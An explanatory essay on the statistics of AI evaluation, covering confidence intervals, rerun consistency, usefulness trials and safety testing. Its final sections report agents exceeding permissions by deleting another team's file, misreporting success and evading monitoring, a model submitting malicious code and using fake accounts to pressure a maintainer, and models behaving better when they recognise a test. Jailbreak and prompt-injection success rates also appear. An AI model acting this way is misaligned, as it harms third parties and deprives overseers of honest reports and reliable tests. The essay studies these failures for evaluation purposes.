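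Comparing more models also increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce 0.75 false positives on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concludes that claims about their ranking require comparing their results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

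### When items are related

The formula for the standard error also assumes that every item provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in German too.

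*Clustered* standard errors allow for this by measuring how strongly the results within each group move together. Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

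The items in DROP and MGSM come in related groups, so their scores are much less precise than the number of items suggests. MGSM's 2,500 items were about as informative as 700 unrelated ones. RACE-H's items are grouped too, but its score loses little precision, so you can't tell from group size alone how much grouping matters.

Suppose model A's 200 tax questions were about 50 clients, with four questions each, and the model got all four right for 39 clients and all four wrong for the other 11. The score would still be 78%, but the test would provide only 50 separate pieces of evidence. The standard error would be about 5.9 points instead of 2.9, and the interval would run from about 67% to 89%.

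None of these methods is new. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons and says that all its routines are decades old. Yet few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used such methods.

### More runs or more items?

Running every item several times and averaging the results reduces the variation between runs, but it can't show how the model would have done on different items. Repeated answers to the same item are related, so an evaluator who runs 200 items ten times still has a sample of 200 for this purpose, rather than 2,000.

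Miller calculates how much reruns reduce the variance of a score when a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the items. With one run per item, two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the runs and one-third from the choice of items. With K runs per item, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the single-run variance. Four runs halve it, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

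For a 200-item test, that means a standard error of 3.5 points with one run, 2.5 points with four, and never less than 2.0 however many runs are added. Four runs produce 800 answers, and one answer to each of 800 different items would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points. New items are therefore better than reruns if they are available, but good ones are expensive to write, while a rerun takes only computing time.

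Reruns help more for comparing two similar models. Pairing already cancels much of the luck in the choice of items, so most of what remains is often variation between runs. According to Wang, two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 items, must typically be about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant without pairing or reruns. Either method alone reduces this to about 8 points, and together they reduce it to between 2 and 4. A developer testing a small change to a model should therefore use both.

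### Getting it right once or every time

A model's average score also doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 80%. The first always solves the same 80% of items and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each item. Over five independent tries, the first model's pass@5 (the share of items solved at least once) and pass^5 (the share solved every time) are both still 80%. The second model's pass@5 is nearly 100%, but its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

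Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why it matters whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. If it always fails on the same identifiable kind of task, its users can send those tasks to a person, but if its failures change from run to run, they have to check everything. A single run gives both kinds of system the same score, and only repeated runs can tell them apart.

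Real models fall somewhere in between. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, run in one scaffold, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on an average try, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The pass@5 figure is useful to someone who can test five patches and keep one that works. Someone who can't recognise the right answer may only get more wrong ones from the four extra tries. Pass^5 is the better measure for a system that must do the same job repeatedly without supervision.

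An overall score can also stay steady while many individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times, and its quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this kind of consistency on tasks that are easy for people. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original and three variants that test the same skill, for example with different names or a different layout.

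The Google researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. A single mistake can lower it sharply. Suppose a model answers three prompts correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the fourth prompt's six runs, and only five of them avoid the failure, so the family scores 33%.

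The five top-ranked models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Four of the 18 models show how the gap varies:

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
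| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like the model that always fails the same items. If each of its answers independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did better than that because most of its failures were on a few prompts that it almost always got wrong. GPT-6 Luna is much less predictable. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts it failed in only some runs.

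Variants of the same task were also less alike than they look. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Testing only one wording of that task could have made the models look much better or much worse.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the benchmark contains far more traps than ordinary use does. These figures therefore don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original prompts right, less than the leading models scored on a single try. Nobody asked the volunteers to repeat a prompt or answer its variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

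### Consistency in agents and chatbots

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as finding information on the web, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it.

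Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. For each task, the value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets only 0.36. Average consistency was low for every model tested. A broader reliability score includes how well agents cope with reworded instructions and technical faults, and whether they can tell when they have failed. This score improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

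Outcome consistency is easy to misread because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that doesn't make them better choices. The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 26 tasks are very few. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a higher score will be more dependable.

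Chatbot users can also get different answers to the same question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But the charity found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model gave no coherent answer. Some of the variation may have come from updates to the chatbots during the ten weeks, which a benchmark run in a single afternoon would miss. Twenty-two questions are too few to show how common such failures are.

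### Publishing the best run

Variation between runs also gives developers a way to raise a score without improving the model. If a developer runs a test ten times and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of ten is on average about 2.3 points above the model's true average on those items. DeepSWE-preview's ten runs in that scaffold averaged 34.4%, and the best reached 37.0%. If its developer had published only the 37.0%, the model would have appeared better than a rival at 35%, even though its average was lower.

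The best run can also hide how unreliable a model is. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software and ran each task three times. On one task about expense claims, Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen couldn't repeat it.

The same bias arises when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently with the same standard deviation of 1.5 points. The version with the highest score will on average appear about 2.8 points better than it is. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since choosing that version is a normal part of development.

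For repeated runs of one model, the remedy is to publish the average of all the runs. When a developer has picked the highest-scoring version of a model, it can discard the winning score and run the test again, which removes the luck of that run. But the version may also have won because it happened to suit those test items, and it would keep that advantage in every rerun. Only a test on items that weren't used to choose the version can remove it.

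## Does a high score show that a system is useful at work?

A high score shows that a system often produces correct outputs on a test, but not how much better people do their jobs with the system. Researchers have to measure that separately.

Doctors make the same distinction about diagnostic tests. A test's accuracy is how often it gives the right result, and its *clinical utility* is how much patients benefit when doctors use it. A scan could find every tumour and still help nobody, for instance if patients would have had the same treatment anyway. To find out whether a scan helps, researchers compare patients who had it with similar patients who didn't.

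A correct output is only one step in getting work done. Someone first has to choose a task worth doing and give the system the information it needs. Then someone has to understand the output, decide whether to trust it and fit it into the rest of the job. One undetected error can outweigh the benefit of many correct outputs, and finishing a step sooner doesn't help if the work then waits for somebody else.

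### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and usefulness in a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

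The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

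Part of the loss happened during the conversations. This is how often each model mentioned a relevant condition:

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | Talking with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more later. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

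The rest of the loss came after the model had replied, because participants often left out a correct condition that it had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. About 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have predicted how people performed when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where the people using it scored below 20%. When a model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

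The study took place in 2024, so all three models are old, and the participants weren't actually ill. Newer models may be better at getting the necessary facts from people, but LLMs used for medical advice still have trouble with this. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on whether they could tell when a patient's message lacked necessary information. Even with a prompt designed to help, the models recognised only about a third of those cases.

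*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and a tidy written case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one in 66 cases. An exam question gives the model a case that is already written up, so the model doesn't have to question the patient.

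Hospital records raise a similar problem. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* describes a test in which models chose between two kinds of heart valve operation for 80 patients. Given the original reports, the models agreed poorly with the hospital's specialists, with a kappa of 0.22 at best. When people summarised the cases and added the relevant guidelines to the prompt, the best kappa was 0.63. Someone has to write those summaries, and the time this takes must be subtracted from any time the model saves.

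People who know more may get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students may have known which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to reject. But the two trials also used different cases and models, so training may not fully explain the difference between their results. Expertise also doesn't always help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

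### Would the project accept the code?

A software project's maintainers decide which changes go into it. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks (METR, 2026). The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a model or a person had written a patch.

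The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal, so METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24 points below the score from the automated tests (35 points without the adjustment). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The tests rarely rejected good patches in this sample. Maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. However, other audits have found many overly strict tests in SWE-bench.

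METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models can do. A human programmer would get the reviewer's comments and try again, but the models had only one attempt, and better prompts might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models. The result still shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench doesn't mean a project could merge 60% of a model's patches as they are.

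Even a patch that deserves to be merged takes time to check. Suppose a task takes a programmer t minutes by hand, checking the model's version takes c minutes, and the model succeeds with probability p. If a failed attempt means starting again by hand, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p)t.

If a person checks each of a model's results and redoes the task when the model fails, the average time they spend per task is c + (1 − p)t, where c is the time to check a result, p is the model's success rate, and t is the time the person needs to do the task alone. This is less than t only if c is less than pt. For a 60-minute task and a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the average is 27 minutes if checking takes 15 minutes and 62 minutes if checking takes 50, even though the model's score is the same in both cases.

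Missed failures can matter even more. Suppose the programmer misses one failure in ten during the 15-minute check, and each missed failure later takes 30 hours to fix. That adds 36 minutes to the average task, which erases the whole gain. If failures are also unpredictable from one run to the next, the programmer can't save time by checking only the risky tasks.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

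In early 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI sped up real programming work. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39% longer), even though the best models at the time could solve about 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

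METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

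These are the estimates from both trials:

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the raw numbers alone aren't proof of a speed-up. But METR (2026) thinks its estimates are likely to be too low, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial were probably the ones that AI helped most. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up at 6%, with figures from 5% to 25% depending on context.

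The 19% slowdown was a sound result for those developers and the tools of early 2025, but the later data make it a poor guide to current tools. People still cite it as evidence that AI coding tools don't work. Nobody has a good estimate of how much current tools slow down or speed up these developers.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that a better model can also be more useful to people working with it. But the study was a pilot with a single task that had a clear measure of success, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

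### Time that workers say they save

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and usually show larger gains from AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

A gain in speed differs from a gain in value partly because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build, in an hour, an interactive dashboard that would otherwise take a week. But the project had little need for the dashboard, and the researcher would never have spent a week on it.

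Respondents may also be wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also contain unusually keen users.

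### More code than software

A real gain in one person's output may not reach the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent, output rose by these multiples:

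| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer mentions hearing that developers can now do in minutes what used to take a day, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that four app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people haven't found them yet.

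Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and manage the releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how much this limits the gains, suppose that code X and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is

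Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in 718 companies by comparing those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30%. The number of finished work items rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. Neither study randomly assigned the tools, so some difference between adopters and others could still affect the results.

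AI companies may be an exception. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. However, the measure of improvement was largely performance on well-defined tasks, much like a benchmark, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

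### Benchmarks made from paid work

Some benchmarks try to measure usefulness at work more directly by testing tasks that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped to write its tasks, which include making spreadsheets and slide decks from reference files. Some leaderboards report GDPval results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. An Elo rating shows which model tends to win a comparison, but it doesn't show how often the work would be good enough for an employer to use.

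The Remote Labor Index comes closer to showing whether a system is useful at work. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge that a client would find the AI's work at least as good.

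When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Better models and better scaffolds both contributed to the rise. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

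Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each with 65% of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a later round, in which none of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. These results show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of one employer's standard, though 11 tasks from one research group are weak evidence about other jobs.

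Ordinary scores predict results on these more realistic tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, were "economic" ones, which imitate professional work or jobs with many steps. Zhu predicted the scores on each economic benchmark from the other 11 benchmarks, whose simple average explained 77% of the variation.

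Some of that success comes from comparing old models with new ones, since newer models do better at nearly everything. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46%. A buyer usually chooses between models of about the same age, so the average is probably less helpful for that choice. The 11 predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so this wasn't a test of whether exam scores alone predict professional work.

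Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct, which is a question of construct validity. They didn't form a separate factor under a rule fixed in advance. But describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised the explained variation from 77% to 81%. This improvement was statistically significant with the methods that predicted best, but reversed with tree-based methods, which predicted worse. It was just as large for the other eight benchmarks, so a single average seems to leave out information about all of them. It therefore makes sense to publish GDPval scores separately, even though they mostly follow the general trend.

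Zhu had no measure of performance on the job, so the study can't show whether a high GDPval score predicts it. Realistic tasks leave out a lot of what happens at work. In a freelance project, somebody has already decided what the client needs and collected the files. The client in a benchmark doesn't change the brief halfway through, and the score doesn't reflect mistakes that would only be discovered later, such as an error in building plans found after a year.

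These tests can also understate usefulness. An animation that needs another hour's work counts as a failure in the Remote Labor Index, although a professional might gladly use it as a starting point.

### What would show that a system is useful?

The best evidence is a trial that compares people who have the system with people who work as they do now. Bean and colleagues did this by letting their control group use search engines. If they had compared the chatbots with no help, the chatbots might have looked useful. A trial should measure final results, such as correct treatment or finished projects, and its measure of time should include preparing the input and checking the output. METR's second trial shows the advantage of starting early, before people refuse to work without the system.

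An organisation that can't run a trial can start by piloting the system in one department. It needs to compare outcomes during the pilot with outcomes recorded beforehand, or in a similar department without the system, because otherwise it can't tell whether the system caused a change. Counting how many staff use the system, or asking whether they like it, doesn't answer that question.

Some problems only appear after a system is in general use, because they are rare or because the users, tasks or model have changed. One way to catch them is to introduce the system in stages and reduce the checking as evidence builds up. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe only from a short list of topical acne treatments, without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

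This limits the harm while there is still little evidence. If the doctor finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, using a 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the doctor notices every error, which is less certain when the AI's suggestion is already on the screen.

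The reviews can show whether the prescriptions were reasonable. Judging whether the service is useful would also require checking how patients' skin responded, how many had side effects, and how their results compared with those of similar patients who saw a doctor. The weekly sample could reveal a sudden change, such as after a model update, but a small sample would be slow to catch rare errors. If the doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week, an error that affected one patient in 100 would turn up about once every five weeks.

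## Does a good score show that a system is safe?

A system that does its job well can still cause harm, so developers and governments also test models for safety. Most safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists attacks, has dangerous knowledge or misbehaves during tasks.

### What safety benchmarks count

A refusal benchmark is a set of requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for help with a poisoning, and the score is the share it refuses. A model that refused every request would get 100%, so evaluators also need harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse asking which dose of a painkiller is fatal. They also need a rule for scoring replies that refuse and then give the instructions anyway.

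Tests of resistance to attack measure how hard it is to get around a model's refusals. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around them. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read while working for someone else. Evaluators usually report the share of attacks that succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, points out that this share depends on what the attacker can see, how many tries they get and how the grader treats partial help. A model that resists 99% of single attempts may still fail against nearly everyone who tries a few hundred times.

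A high score on a dangerous-knowledge test is a bad result, because it means the model can answer expert-level questions about viruses or chemical weapons, or break into a practice network.

Misconduct tests give an agent an ordinary job and count how often it cheats, misreports the result or exceeds its permissions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

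These scores describe a model under test conditions. The harm it does in use also depends on who uses it, what it can access, which safeguards surround it and what happens when it fails. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in 100 jobs is a nuisance on a laptop with backups, but a disaster if it is working on a hospital's only copy of its records. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus poses less risk in a laboratory with vetted staff than on a public website. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore has separate sections on capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how).

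Test conditions can also make a model look less safe than the product customers get. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests hacking skills, it switches off some safety filters to find out what a malicious user could do with the model. Until recently, it also gave models internet access by default.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 independent requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

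(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If users then send the model 10 million similar requests, it could fail anywhere from zero to about 30,000 times. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million requests, the evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

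The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the evaluator ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario. The test then contains only 50 independent trials, so the bound rises to about 6%, and 10 million requests could include nearly 600,000 failures.

Graders miss failures too. UK AISI uses a language model to spot cheating in its tests, and because the model can miss cases, it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound in the original example doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

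The bound also doesn't cover requests that differ from those in the test. Records of real use can help show whether real requests differ in this way. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A model that seriously misrepresented its success in 2% of sessions would almost certainly be caught at least once in 1,000 similar trials. If it passed them all, the trials probably didn't resemble real work.

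Attackers look for the requests that the test left out. The security company Gray Swan holds contests in which people compete to get round models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, so the average rate is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% against the least resistant.

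Even at a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. The attacker may then be able to reuse the successful prompt or pass it on.

How long an attack takes is more informative about a system's safety than a pass or a fail. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a 2025 UK government announcement, describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules, from minutes to several hours. The safeguards had improved, but the testers could still get round them in every system they tried.

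### Stated judgement and conduct

A model can also know the right answer and do something else. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge that required them to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

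*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed that run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, all suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

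With more than about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

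A benchmark made up of questions about whether an action is acceptable would not have detected this problem. That may not matter much for a chatbot that only gives advice, but evaluators of agents have to look at what the agents do.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour is. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

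| Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

### When the model recognises the test

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise the test. While working, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from evaluation awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

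Awareness of being tested has since become very common in some evaluations. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A clean result could be much less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model passes all 1,000 trials but suspects a test in 960 of them, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Forty clean trials leave an upper bound of about 7% on its rate of bad behaviour. This assumption is pessimistic, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

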